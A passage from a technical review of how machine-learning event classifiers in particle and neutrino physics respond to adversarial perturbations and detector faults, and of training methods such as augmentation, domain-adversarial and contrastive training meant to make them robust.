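$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda_{\chi^2}\,\chi^2 - \lambda_\Delta\,\langle z_i^2\rangle, \qquad z_i = \frac{x'_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse. The second is the histogram penalty, which grows if the distribution of any input changes. The program uses smoothed bins for this penalty because an ordinary histogram changes only when an event moves from one bin to another, and so provides no gradient for the search. The third term is the prior, which is the average squared shift in units of the measurement error.

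The program then repeats the update

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left[x' + \alpha\, e^{-z^2/2}\,\text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}})\right]$$

for 15 or 20 steps. It calculates the gradient and moves each input a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the objective. The exponential factor shortens the step for inputs that have already moved far: to 61% at one standard deviation, 14% at two and 1% at three. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any input that has crossed its limit to the nearest allowed value. Physicists and computer scientists call this procedure projected gradient descent, although here it climbs.

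As printed, the formula for the prior limits only the size of the changes, although the study says that it penalises one-sided shifts and favours changes that average to zero. The average of $z^2$ is 1 whether every event moves up by one standard deviation or half move up and half move down by that amount. The histogram penalty does more to prevent one-sided shifts, since moving a whole sample changes its distribution.

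The team tested three networks on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The first, with 12 inputs, separates top-quark pairs from W pairs. The second, a graph network that links neighbouring tracks, separates quark jets from gluon jets. The third, a transformer, decides whether an event's missing momentum exceeds 60 GeV. The fooling ratios were 2–3%. The table gives the signal efficiency at fixed background rejection, and the loss for a few simple cuts on the same perturbed events.

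| Task | Network's efficiency, clean → perturbed | Network's loss | Loss with simple cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |

For the first task, the AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.815. Another network, trained to tell clean top-quark events from perturbed ones, did no better than guessing (AUC 0.495). Most of the events that changed class were already close to the threshold, so these small perturbations were enough to push them across it.

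The study concludes that simple cuts are much less sensitive to the perturbations than neural networks. Only the first task clearly supports this, because in the other two the losses agree within their errors. Those errors are probably too large, since they ignore the pairing between clean and perturbed events. The table also makes the cuts look slightly more robust than they are. The network's background rejection stayed fixed, so its whole loss appears in the efficiency, but the cuts also lost some rejection (0.7 points in the quark–gluon task).

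A more serious problem is that the search targeted only the network. The cuts for the first task require a leading jet above 60 GeV. Within the limits, a jet of 61 GeV could be shifted to about 57 GeV and fail, but the search would favor that shift only if it also helped fool the network. A fair comparison would include a second search aimed at the cuts.

The smallest network lost the most performance. The study suggests that this network depends on a few dominant quantities, while the larger ones base their decisions on many tracks. This is possible, but each network did a different task with a different kind of input, so the results cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the task. When Nachman and Shimmin compared two networks on the same jets, the one with 192 inputs lost more performance than the one that used four properties.

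### Could a detector produce these changes?

*Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, whose nine authors all worked on MiniFool, criticises that earlier method for allowing one-sided shifts of a whole sample, which distort the distributions. The paper argues that realistic uncertainties should look like random fluctuations around zero.

The second part of this objection is hard to accept. Many real calibration errors are one-sided, such as a wrong electron lifetime or a gain error shared by a whole wire plane, so a search that excludes one-sided shifts leaves out some of the most common detector errors.

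A one-sided shift also tends to do much less harm than a tailored one. Suppose a linear score sums 600 contributions of +0.1 and 500 of −0.1, for a total of 10. The three kinds of 5% change then affect the score very differently.

| Change to the inputs | Typical shift in a score of 10 |
|---|---|
| Each input up or down by 5% at random | 0.17 |
| All inputs up by 5% (a gain error) | 0.5 |
| Each input up or down by 5%, in the worst direction | 5.5 |

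The best defence of the zero-mean requirement is that physicists already look for one-sided shifts. They compare distributions in control regions and assign standard systematic uncertainties to known calibration errors. These attacks are meant to find the errors those checks miss. On this view, excluding visible shifts is reasonable, but the result then covers only hidden errors, not errors in calibration.

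The simulation already smears each track randomly by the detector's resolution. If the resolution is 2%, a simulated momentum is typically wrong by 2% before any attack. Physicists do not know how far the simulated smearing differs from the real smearing, but the difference is usually much smaller than the resolution. An attack that moves each momentum by several times the resolution, in a direction chosen to cause an error, therefore allows far more than the actual uncertainty.

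Some perturbed events are internally inconsistent. Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, applied the gradient sign method to a jet tagger with 184 inputs and capped each change at 25% of the original value. They altered the properties of individual tracks separately from the summary quantities calculated from those tracks, so the two no longer had to agree. Nachman and Shimmin avoided this by recalculating the high-level network's four quantities from the altered jet.

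The missing-momentum task in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics* has a similar flaw. It allows a 4% error in a track's momentum along one axis perpendicular to the beam but only 0.1% along the other. An error in the size of the momentum would change both components by the same percentage. Changing one alone by 12% can turn a track by about three degrees, far more than a tracker's error in measuring the track's direction. The stated reason for restricting the second component is to avoid artificial distortions of the momentum balance, but changing both components together would have been more physical.

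The most serious objection is that the search perturbs each event separately. In the task with 12 inputs and 100,000 events, it can choose up to 1.2 million numbers. A detector is in one state at a time, described by a much smaller set of gains, voltages, positions and dead channels, and all events recorded in that state share them. The searches on labelled simulation also use each event's true class to choose the direction of its perturbation, and a detector does not have that information.

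Nachman and Shimmin concede much of this. They compare the attacker to a demon between the collision and its measurement, and say that no such demon exists. They still consider the attack useful, because a network that withstands the worst case should also withstand milder errors. If it fails, the result is only an upper bound on realistic harm, possibly a very loose one. They add that nobody can show the harmful changes are impossible, because nobody has a complete model of the uncertainties in hundreds of dimensions.

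Their second attack is also a partial answer, because it applies one fixed function to every jet, as a real measurement effect or a simulation error might. This resembles a detector state more closely than a separate search for each event does, although a flexible network can still learn to treat signal-like and background-like jets differently.

Bechtle and colleagues generated perturbed Higgs events with one network and classified them with others of the same design, trained from different starting weights. On average, about 70% of the events still changed class, though this figure includes the original network, which raises it slightly. A harmful change therefore need not be tailored to one exact set of weights, which makes it somewhat more plausible that an accidental error in the simulation could have a similar effect.

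The second piece of evidence suggests the opposite. The team trained a detector network to recognise perturbed events in the top-quark and W-pair task, then ran it on real CMS collisions from 2012. It accepted real and simulated events as clean at almost the same rate, about 80% even at strict thresholds. If the simulation's errors resembled the attack's perturbations, the network should have flagged many more of the real events. Such errors are therefore unlikely to be widespread, but a network trained on one attack may not recognise other simulation errors.

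### Turning an attack into an uncertainty

*Uncovering Hidden Systematics* proposes estimating a classifier's hidden uncertainty from its loss of performance on perturbed data. The physicist first sets limits on the perturbations from known measurement errors, without tuning them to strengthen or weaken the attack. The physicist then generates the perturbed sample and confirms that its distributions and correlations match those of the clean sample, and that a separate network cannot tell the two apart. Finally, the original classifier runs on both samples, and the difference in performance is the estimate.

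For the top-quark task, if the perturbed efficiency were correct, dividing by the clean efficiency would give a rate 3.3% too low. The study describes such an estimate as a conservative envelope, not a prediction that the bias exists.

The estimate may be too high, because no detector state produces the change, or too low, because a search can stop before it finds the worst case. It is conservative only if the first error outweighs the second. Nachman and Shimmin note that a successful attack gives only a lower bound on the upper bound. When the team repeated the top-quark test with a different objective, the efficiency fell by 2.8 points instead of 2.0, a difference within the errors.

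Bechtle and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure. They first discard the perturbed events that a detector network recognises, which cut the fooling ratio for the Higgs task to 5–8%. If the remaining ratio lies within the known physical uncertainties, and real data contain no more suspicious events than the simulation does, the analyst adds no extra uncertainty. Otherwise the analyst looks for a physical cause and considers adding an uncertainty only after finding none.

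This order is sensible because finding the fault is more useful than having an unexplained number. But a fooling ratio cannot be compared directly with an uncertainty on an efficiency. If 5% of events change class, half in each direction, the number of selected events may not change.

The size of the result also depends heavily on the limits on the perturbation. The fooling ratio was 89% when single events could move freely and 2–3% when they had to stay within a few measurement errors, though the tasks also differed. Attacks are therefore more useful for comparing two classifiers under the same limits than for setting an error bar. To set an error bar, the physicist would need to show that the perturbed sample corresponds to a possible fault in the detector or the simulation.

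### Searching over faults a detector can have

Most of these attacks alter reconstructed quantities, such as track momentum or jet mass. Dead channels and space charge act well before reconstruction. Dead channels can split or remove tracks, which changes the number of inputs as well as their values. The attacks on jets keep the list of particles fixed, and Nachman and Shimmin point out that theirs could neither add nor split particles.

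The attack on IceCube's images is the exception because it changes recorded signals, but it cannot create a false signal in an empty pixel. It is also unlikely to imitate a dead sensor, because every lit pixel of that sensor would have to fall by ten of its assumed standard deviations. Space charge is a different kind of fault, since it moves signal from one pixel to another and follows the same map in every event.

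A search can respect these facts if it looks for the worst fault setting instead of the worst input. Let $k$ stand for a fault, such as the loss of one electronics board, and let $\ell(x_i, k)$ be 1 if that fault makes the classifier misclassify event $i$ and 0 otherwise. The physicist wants the left side of

$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k\, \ell(x_i, k)$$

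The left side applies the same fault to all events, while the right side gives each event the fault that is worst for it, as in an event-by-event attack. MicroBooNE's 8,256 channels would fill 43 boards of 192 channels each. Suppose that each event is misclassified only when one particular board is lost, and that these boards are spread evenly across the events. Losing any one board then misclassifies 1 in 43 events, so the left side is 2.3%, while the right side is 100%.

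The physicist can find the worst dead board, or pair of dead boards, by testing every one. A classifier as fast as the convolutional network at Irvine would take four minutes to process 10,000 events, so testing all 43 boards one at a time would take about three hours. Testing all 903 pairs of boards would take two and a half days, and testing all 8,256 single wires would take about 23 days. These times exclude the earlier processing, which the physicist should rerun at least for the worst cases.

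The gradient can shorten the list of single wires. To a first approximation, silencing wire $w$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta L_w \approx -\sum_t x_{w,t}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{w,t}}$$

where $x_{w,t}$ is the signal on the wire at time $t$. One gradient calculation per event gives this estimate for every wire at once. It can be inaccurate, because setting a strong signal to zero is a large change, so the physicist should test the highest-ranked wires directly. The final measurement also needs fresh events, since the worst of thousands of wires will owe part of its rank to chance.

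Channels already known to be dead need no search, because a test can apply the existing map of them. The search would show which further failure would do the most harm, and so which board to monitor most closely or repair first. The same approach would work for space charge, electron lifetime and gain. Each would have one value shared by all events, searched over a range taken from measurements.

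None of the studies described here ran this search on an event classifier. In their SBND tests, Abratenko and colleagues used faults they had chosen in advance, such as a band of dead wires. The closest to a systematic sweep is *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), in which Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues tested the electronics that run a network. The network helps decide which collisions the Belle II experiment in Japan records. They simulated 1,442,840 radiation-induced bit flips across 211,245 signals in the circuit, about seven per signal.

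They looked for stalled processing, missed deadlines and corrupted data packets rather than wrong classifications. Their estimates of the average time to failure differed by up to 78.7%, depending on whether they monitored only the output or also the intermediate stages. A sweep over detector faults could likewise record the hits and tracks after each processing step as well as the final class. This would show whether a harmful fault first causes problems in the reconstruction or in the classifier.

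## Training classifiers to withstand detector faults

When a fault test exposes a weakness, the physicist can try to remove it by training the network differently. Ordinary training minimises a loss, usually the cross-entropy

$$L_0(x, y) = -\ln f_y(x)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score that the network gives to the true class $y$ of event $x$. A score of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.69. The methods in this section change which events enter this loss, or add a penalty to it.

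Special training isn't always necessary. In *Improving the Performance and Assessing the Robustness of Machine Learning Reconstruction*, Kunkler, Caratelli and Fang (2025) added NuGraph2, a network that labels individual hits, to a MicroBooNE selection of electron neutrinos. They compared nominal events with events whose pulses had been reshaped to match real data. They don't mention training against detector faults, yet the detector uncertainty fell from 13% of the selection efficiency to 6.7%, because the efficiency more than doubled, from 9.2% to 21.0%. In absolute terms, the uncertainty rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

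### Adding simulated faults to the training sample

Augmentation trains the network on faulty copies of events and keeps the original labels:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = L_0\big(T(x;\, s,\, r),\, y\big)$$

Here $T$ is a fault operator of the kind used in fault tests. The software usually draws a new fault each time it uses an event, and leaves some events clean. This training works with any architecture and takes little extra computation if the fault is a simple edit of the image. Masking bands of wires during training stopped the SBND network from finding false signal in a dead band. But training on dead wires made Carloni and colleagues' networks slightly overestimate the energy of most clean showers.

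Augmentation prepares a network only for the faults the physicist thought to include, and sometimes it doesn't help even with similar faults. In *Contrastive Learning for Robust Representations of Neutrino Data*, Wilkinson, Radev and Alonso-Monsalve (2025) trained a classifier to sort simulated particles in a pixel-readout LArTPC into protons, pions, muons, photons and electrons. During training, they rotated and shifted the events, deleted some of the points that held charge, and multiplied the charge at each remaining point by a separate random factor.

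They then tested the classifier on samples of simulated events, called "throws", each with random values for nine electronics settings. The standard deviation was 2% for the gain, the discriminator threshold and two reference voltages, 10% for the rise time and three kinds of noise, and 20% for the pedestal voltage, which determines the reading when there is no signal. The classifier was right on 87.3% of nominal events, but on 54% of events in one of the throws.

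The new settings changed the charge, deleted some points and moved others, much as the augmentation had. The failure may have occurred because the augmentation rescaled every point independently, so the errors largely averaged out over a track. An error in the gain or the pedestal voltage shifts all the points together. Augmentation with gain errors should therefore include shared errors as well as independent ones.

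### Penalising inconsistent answers

Stability training keeps the clean event in the ordinary loss and uses the faulty copy $x'$ only to check that the network's answer stays the same. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) gives the loss as

$$L = L_0(x, y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs and $\alpha$ determines how much that difference matters. For classifiers, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) uses a cross-entropy:

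$$D = -\sum_j f_j(x)\,\ln f_j(x')$$

Suppose a network assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.1 to a clean event. If it assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the noisy copy, $D$ is 0.55. If it assigns the copy the same scores as the clean event, $D$ falls to 0.33.

*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) points out that augmentation applies the label to the altered event, while stability training separates classification from consistency between the original and altered events. The consistency term in the loss contains no label, so physicists could in principle calculate it for real events with simulated faults added. The main drawback is memory use, because the software has to hold the results for both copies of an event at once.

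The separation also has drawbacks. If the network misclassifies the clean event, the penalty pushes it to misclassify the faulty copy too. Some faults also destroy information, so the network's scores for the two copies should differ. When dead wires hide the first 3 cm of an electron's shower, the classifier should become less certain that the particle was an electron. A large $\alpha$ works against this, because the network can reduce the penalty only by giving the faulty copy too much confidence or the clean one too little. Augmentation avoids this conflict because it lets the network score the two copies differently.

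Stability training is therefore best suited to mild faults, such as a small rise in noise. The 2018 paper presents a version for Gaussian noise and does not claim that this version alone protects against worst-case perturbations. The evidence comes from ordinary images, and none of the particle-physics studies described here applies the method to an event classifier.

### Removing features that differ between simulation and data

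Augmentation and stability training both need a model of the fault. Domain-adversarial training tries to do without one by using unlabelled real data. It splits the network into a feature extractor $F$, which turns an event into a list of numbers, and a classifier $C$, which assigns the class. A third network, the domain classifier $D$, receives the same numbers and tries to tell whether the event was simulated or real. The feature extractor and the classifier minimise

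$$L = L_{\text{class}}\big(C(F(x_{\text{sim}})),\, y\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}\big(D(F(x)),\, d\big)$$

where $d$ is 0 for simulation and 1 for data. The domain classifier minimises $L_{\text{domain}}$. Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor gains by making the domain classifier fail, so it tends to drop features that differ between simulation and data. In practice, programmers insert a gradient reversal layer between the two. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back.

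Ideally, the domain classifier ends up with an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. But a domain classifier that is too small or badly trained will also get 50%. It is therefore safer to freeze the features after training, train a new, larger domain classifier on them, and check that it also does no better than guessing.

Neutrino physicists first used the method on MINERvA, a Fermilab detector with slabs of iron, lead and carbon between layers of plastic scintillator. In *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find which of 11 segments along the beam contained the interaction. Since real events have no labels, they used a second simulation in place of data and hid its labels during training.

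Perdue and colleagues changed the simulated physics rather than the detector. Accuracy hardly changed when they altered the neutrino beam's energy, or trained on events with few particles and tested on events with many. But accuracy fell when they trained on a simulation in which particles left the nucleus without scattering and tested on one that included scattering. Adding unlabelled events from the second simulation to the training data more than recovered this loss. The network was then more accurate than one trained on labelled events from the second simulation, though it had twice as many events to train on. When they kept the total number of events the same, the network recovered only part of the loss.

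### The ICARUS light-signal classifier

The next test, at ICARUS, did involve the detector. ICARUS has 360 photomultiplier tubes that record flashes of light in the argon, and its trigger reads them in pairs. In *Neutrino interaction event filtering at liquid argon time projection chambers*, Babicz, Alonso-Monsalve and Dolan (2021) trained a convolutional network to classify the light in a 1.6-microsecond beam window as coming from a neutrino or a cosmic ray. For each pair of tubes, the network received the time of the first signal and a count that reflects how long the signal stayed above threshold. They aimed to discard cosmic rays before the slow reconstruction began, so losing a neutrino was worse than keeping a cosmic ray.

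The team distorted a second simulated sample by adding false signals to the tubes at random times. If a false signal came before the true one, its time replaced the true time. In the "global" version, every tube had the same probability of a false signal. In the "local" version, each tube had its own probability, drawn between zero and a maximum, so local noise labelled "10%" averages 5%.

With 10% local noise, domain-adversarial training raised the neutrino selection efficiency from 81.14% to 97.21%. Background rejection, the share of cosmic-ray events that the network discards, fell from 76.17% to 73.58%, so about 11% more cosmic-ray events passed. With 10% global noise, the efficiency rose from 65.37% to 94.30%, but the rejection fell much further, from 79.47% to 56.20%, which more than doubled the number of cosmic-ray events that passed.

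Babicz, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues found smaller efficiency gains in a fuller study with a revised network (*Adversarial methods to reduce simulation bias in neutrino interaction event filtering*, 2022). The table gives efficiency and rejection at a fixed score threshold of 0.5.

| Simulated noise (2022 study) | Ordinary network: efficiency, rejection | Domain-adversarial network: efficiency, rejection |
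|---|---|---|
| 5% local | 90.2%, 74.8% | 89.9%, 75.0% |
| 10% local | 81.9%, 75.7% | 90.2%, 73.3% |
| 5% global | 81.0%, 75.8% | 89.7%, 72.1% |
| 10% global | 66.4%, 79.0% | 88.8%, 71.0% |

Part of the ordinary network's loss of efficiency came only from a shift in its scores. Adding 10% global noise made both neutrinos and cosmic rays look more like cosmic rays, so efficiency fell while rejection rose. Moving the threshold until the rejection was 75% raised the ordinary network's efficiency from 66.4% to 74.7%. At the same rejection, the domain-adversarial network reached 86.0%. The new training therefore improved efficiency by about 11 points, not the 22 implied by the table. ICARUS could adjust the threshold this way with real data, because events recorded while the beam is off are known to be cosmic rays.

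The team also gave the network the labels of half of the distorted cosmic rays during training. At 75% rejection, this raised the efficiency under 10% local noise from 89.1% to 91.3%. But under 2% global noise, it lowered the efficiency from 93.6% to 89.6%, below the ordinary network's 91.5%.

Domain-adversarial training only slightly reduced performance on undistorted events. At 75% rejection, the ordinary network selected 99.2% of undistorted neutrino events, while the networks trained without labels for the distorted events selected between 98.3% and 99.1%.

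### When simulation and data contain different events

Real data would have been a harder test for the ICARUS method because they contain a different mixture of events. In the 2021 study, neutrinos made up 72% of the labelled training events and 81% of the distorted events. Babicz and colleagues expected cosmic rays to outnumber neutrinos by more than three to one in real data, so less than 25% of events would be neutrinos.

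A domain classifier can exploit such a difference. If neutrinos make up a share $p$ of the simulated events and $q$ of the real ones, and the training uses equal numbers of both, then a domain classifier that knows only each event's class can reach an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p - q|}{2}$$

For the 2021 test this is 54%, close to guessing. For real data with 25% neutrinos, it would be 73%. The feature extractor could lower this to 50% only by discarding the features that distinguish neutrinos from cosmic rays, which the classifier needs. In practice, training would trade one loss off against the other, and the result would depend on $\lambda$.

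The obvious remedy is to give the domain classifier a simulated sample with the same mixture of events as the data. The team at Baikal-GVD, a neutrino telescope in Lake Baikal, gives the domain classifier a simulated sample separate from the labelled training events (*From raw data to neutrino candidates*, 2026). This sample contains equal parts atmospheric neutrinos and air showers (the cascades of particles that cosmic rays start in the atmosphere), whereas downward-going events dominate the real data. Because the sample is separate, the team can adjust its composition without changing the main classifier's training events. With a suitable composition, the domain classifier should respond to errors in the detector model rather than to differences in physics.

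But the mixture may be what physicists are trying to measure. At MINERvA, the share of interactions in each slab depends on how often neutrinos interact with iron, lead and carbon, and the experiment was built to measure those rates. Perdue and colleagues also noticed that their network tended to assign borderline events to the slabs, which are denser than the scintillator and so contain more interactions in the simulation. If the simulated rates are wrong, matching the mixture to the simulation would introduce the same error into the result.

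### Domain adaptation on real data

Several experiments have since used domain-adversarial training with real data. The best-documented case is CMS's DeepTau, a convolutional network that separates tau leptons that decay to hadrons from jets, electrons and muons. *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (2025) reports that the latest version, trained partly on collision data from 2018, classifies better and gives better agreement between data and simulation than its predecessor. The team changed the training sample, inputs and other training settings at the same time, so the better classification may have little to do with domain adaptation.

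The improved agreement is better evidence, since *Recent advancements in the tau reconstruction and identification techniques in CMS* (2025) compares the network's jet scores with and without domain adaptation. But that comparison uses the dataset that trained the adaptation, where one would expect the agreement to be best. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, because a network can give real and simulated events the same distribution of scores and still misclassify many real ones. The 2018 data also predate the hole that appeared in the CMS pixel tracker in 2023, so the adaptation cannot have accounted for it.

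Two astroparticle experiments have adopted the method for similar reasons. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026) uses it for Carpet-3, an air-shower array in Russia, because the simulation models some variables imperfectly and dropping them would have discarded much of the information about each event. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) applies the method to heavy nuclei recorded by AMS, a detector on the International Space Station, and uses flight data for the domain classifier.

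### Drawing altered copies together

Contrastive pretraining changes the order of the work. It first trains an encoder to give altered copies of one event nearly the same internal representation, and only then trains a classifier on those representations. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the vectors that the network calculates for two copies of the same event. The loss that Wilkinson and colleagues used is

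$$L_{\text{con}} = -\ln \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and a batch contains two other copies, each with a similarity of 0.1 to $z_i$. If the matching copy has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 0.64. If training raises that similarity to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.34. The other copies in the sum prevent the network from giving every event the same vector.

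This version needs no labels, so a physicist could apply it to real data. In the supervised version, the numerator sums over all copies of events in the same class as event $i$:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\ln \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Wilkinson and colleagues compared both versions with the augmented classifier described earlier and with a domain-adversarial network. After contrastive training, they froze the encoder and fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to its output.

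| Training method | Accuracy, nominal events | Accuracy, changed electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with augmentation | 87.3% | As low as 54% |
| Supervised contrastive | 87.0% | 84.5–87.3% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | About 84% | 83.0–84.1% |
| Domain-adversarial | 74% | 65.3–73.5% |

Supervised contrastive training avoided the collapse while barely reducing clean accuracy. It used the same alterations as the augmented classifier, so the difference between them must come from the contrastive loss or the two-stage training, which the study did not test separately. The two-stage training could matter because a logistic regression on frozen features may have less opportunity than a full network to rely on details of the simulated electronics. Training the ordinary classifier, freezing it and fitting a logistic regression to its features would help show whether the two-stage training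 explains the difference.

The domain-adversarial network's poor result is limited evidence against the method. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of adversarial training and a lack of varied examples for each throw. The ICARUS networks lost almost nothing on clean events, so a 13-point loss is not inevitable.

More realistic alterations helped little. Wilkinson and colleagues re-simulated events with different electric fields, electron lifetimes and amounts of diffusion, all within plausible ranges. Pretraining on these copies alone produced no useful features. The copies were so similar that the network could presumably match them without learning much about the particles. Adding them to the stronger alterations brought only marginal gains, even on test events with the same changed settings. Given the computing required, the team advises against adding the copies.

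Strong alterations are risky because the network learns to ignore whatever they change. Rotating events is harmless when particles are equally likely to travel in any direction. But most cosmic-ray muons travel downwards, and a network pretrained to ignore direction would lose a good way of recognising them.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training replaces the random fault with the most harmful change that a search can find:

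$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_0(x + \delta,\, y)$$

The network trains on the altered events, and the search starts again as the weights change. Stein and colleagues had tried this on a jet tagger and tested it with events altered by an attack. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) used a more independent test in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, where "white-box" means that the search can use the network's weights and gradients. They trained networks to distinguish ordinary jets from those produced when a Higgs boson decays to two bottom quarks. The training jets came from one simulation program and the test jets from another. The two programs, Pythia and Herwig, model jet formation differently.

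The team compared four attacks. The fast gradient sign method alters the inputs in one step, and projected gradient descent alters them in several, here five. Sharpness-aware minimisation alters the network's weights, moving them all in the direction that most raises the loss, and its sparse version moves only a selection of them. These two methods are meant to find weights for which small changes do little harm, in the hope that the network will also tolerate small changes in the data.

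The table gives the rejection, here the number of ordinary jets for each one accepted, when the network keeps 85% of Higgs jets.

| Training method | Gradient calculations per update | Trained on Pythia, tested on Herwig | Trained on Herwig, tested on Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 6 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
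| Sharpness-aware | 2 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Sparse sharpness-aware | 1 full, 1 partial | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary, trained on the test program | 1 | 21.2 | 24.2 |

Projected gradient descent recovered 62% of the lost rejection in one direction, but no method recovered more than 29% in the other. The gains are still impressive because every network trained for the same 24 hours, so methods that needed more computation per update made fewer updates. The ranking might be different with only an hour of training.

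Some of the gain may come from greater dependence on jet mass rather than from robustness. Training on altered inputs increased this dependence, and jet mass separates Higgs jets from ordinary ones better in Pythia than in Herwig. Rothen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for why these methods worked better when tested on Pythia. The dependence could also be a disadvantage in a search for a peak in the mass distribution, because a selection that depends on mass can create a false peak in the background.

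Projected gradient descent also improved performance when the training and test jets came from the same program, which suggests that the ordinary network had been overfitting. In the same comparison, the fast gradient sign method slightly reduced performance, and the sparse sharpness-aware method slightly improved it. Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce performance on clean data.

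None of this tests a detector fault. Small changes to a jet's 602 inputs cannot reproduce the effect of a dead pixel module, which removes whole tracks. They are closer to calibration errors, which Rothen and colleagues also did not test.

### Robustness to a different fault

Protecting a classifier against one kind of change often doesn't protect it against another. Rothen and colleagues measured this by calculating how sharply the loss curves when the inputs or the weights change. For Higgs jets in Pythia, projected gradient descent cut the largest curvature for the inputs from 0.84 to 0.056 but raised it for the weights from 0.31 to 0.72. Sharpness-aware training lowered the curvature for the weights to 0.11 but barely changed the curvature for the inputs, which was 0.82.

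IceCube's direction network is a similar case with more realistic faults. It was trained on variations in the ice and tolerated them well, but it did not tolerate extra noise well.

Even a change in the severity of one fault can affect a classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment, Wilkinson and colleagues simulated a detector made of 1 cm scintillator cubes, in which some light leaks from each cube into its neighbours. They trained separate networks at different levels of leakage and tested each one at every level. Supervised contrastive training gave the best accuracy except when the training events contained no leakage. The accuracy of the unsupervised version hardly changed with the level of leakage.

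The ICARUS studies leave open whether a network trained to withstand one detector fault also withstands others. Babicz and colleagues trained a separate domain-adversarial network for each type and level of noise, then tested each network on the same noise and on clean events. They did not report how a network adapted to global noise performs with local noise or a dead tube. If each network withstands only the noise it was trained on, an experiment would have to retrain its network whenever the noise changed, as it might after radiation damage in a silicon detector.

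A physicist can extend the leakage test to different faults. With five faults, this means training one network for each fault and running every network on all five faulty samples and on clean events. The 20 results in which the training and test faults differ are the most informative, because they show how the networks might respond to a fault that nobody has simulated.

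## What classifier errors cost in triggers and measurements

Even a well-trained classifier makes mistakes when the detector changes, and the consequences depend on where the classifier runs. A trigger decides which events to record during data taking, and some readout chips filter signals before they leave the detector. An event wrongly rejected at either stage cannot be recovered. An offline classifier works on stored data, so if physicists discover a fault later, they can correct the calibration, retrain the network and run it again.

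Physicists can still correct for a trigger's losses on average. If they know that it kept 70% of a given type of event, they divide the recorded number by 0.7. But the relative statistical error is then 20% larger than with all the events, and the experiment has to run 43% longer to make up for it. The correction doesn't help a search for a very rare process if the trigger rejects the only five events that occurred, because there are no recorded events to scale up.

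### A classifier inside the pixel chip

After a planned upgrade, the Large Hadron Collider will produce more data in the innermost pixel layers than the detector chips can easily send out. As part of the smartpixels project, which designs classifiers for pixel-detector chips, Shekar and colleagues simulated a small on-chip network that rejects clusters of charge from low-momentum particles. Any clusters it rejected by mistake would be lost permanently. The magnetic field bends low-momentum particles more strongly, so they cross the sensor at a different angle and leave clusters of a different shape.

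Each simulated cluster lies in an array of 21 by 13 pixels. The team summed the charge in each 21-pixel column and gave the network these 13 sums and the position of the hit on the sensor. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and three outputs: high momentum, low momentum with positive charge, and low momentum with negative charge. Its signal efficiency is the share of clusters from particles above 2 GeV that it keeps, and its data reduction is the share of all clusters that it rejects. For the sensor shape planned for CMS, the efficiency was 91.9% and the data reduction was 29.7%.

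To test noise, the team added a random charge to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve of width

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{Q_{\text{base}}^2 + Q_{\text{th}}^2 + \text{ENC}^2}$$

Here $Q_{\text{base}}$ is the fluctuation of the amplifier's baseline, $Q_{\text{th}}$ is the variation in threshold from pixel to pixel, and ENC is the electronic noise expressed as a charge. For a new sensor, these are 12, 50–60 and 55 electrons, for a total of 75–82 electrons. The tests went up to 100 electrons.

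The results in the table are for sensors with 50 by 12.5 micrometre pixels, except for the 30–60 point loss, which also applies to the sensor planned for CMS. An inverse femtobarn is a unit of accumulated collisions, equal to roughly 80 trillion at this collider.

| Simulated condition | With the old weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 100 electrons | Considerable loss | Efficiency within 3 points of the original, data reduction within 6 |
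| One masked pixel | Within 1% of normal | Not needed |
| Radiation damage, up to 1,100 inverse femtobarns | Efficiency 30–60 points lower | Efficiency within 7 points, data reduction within 2 |
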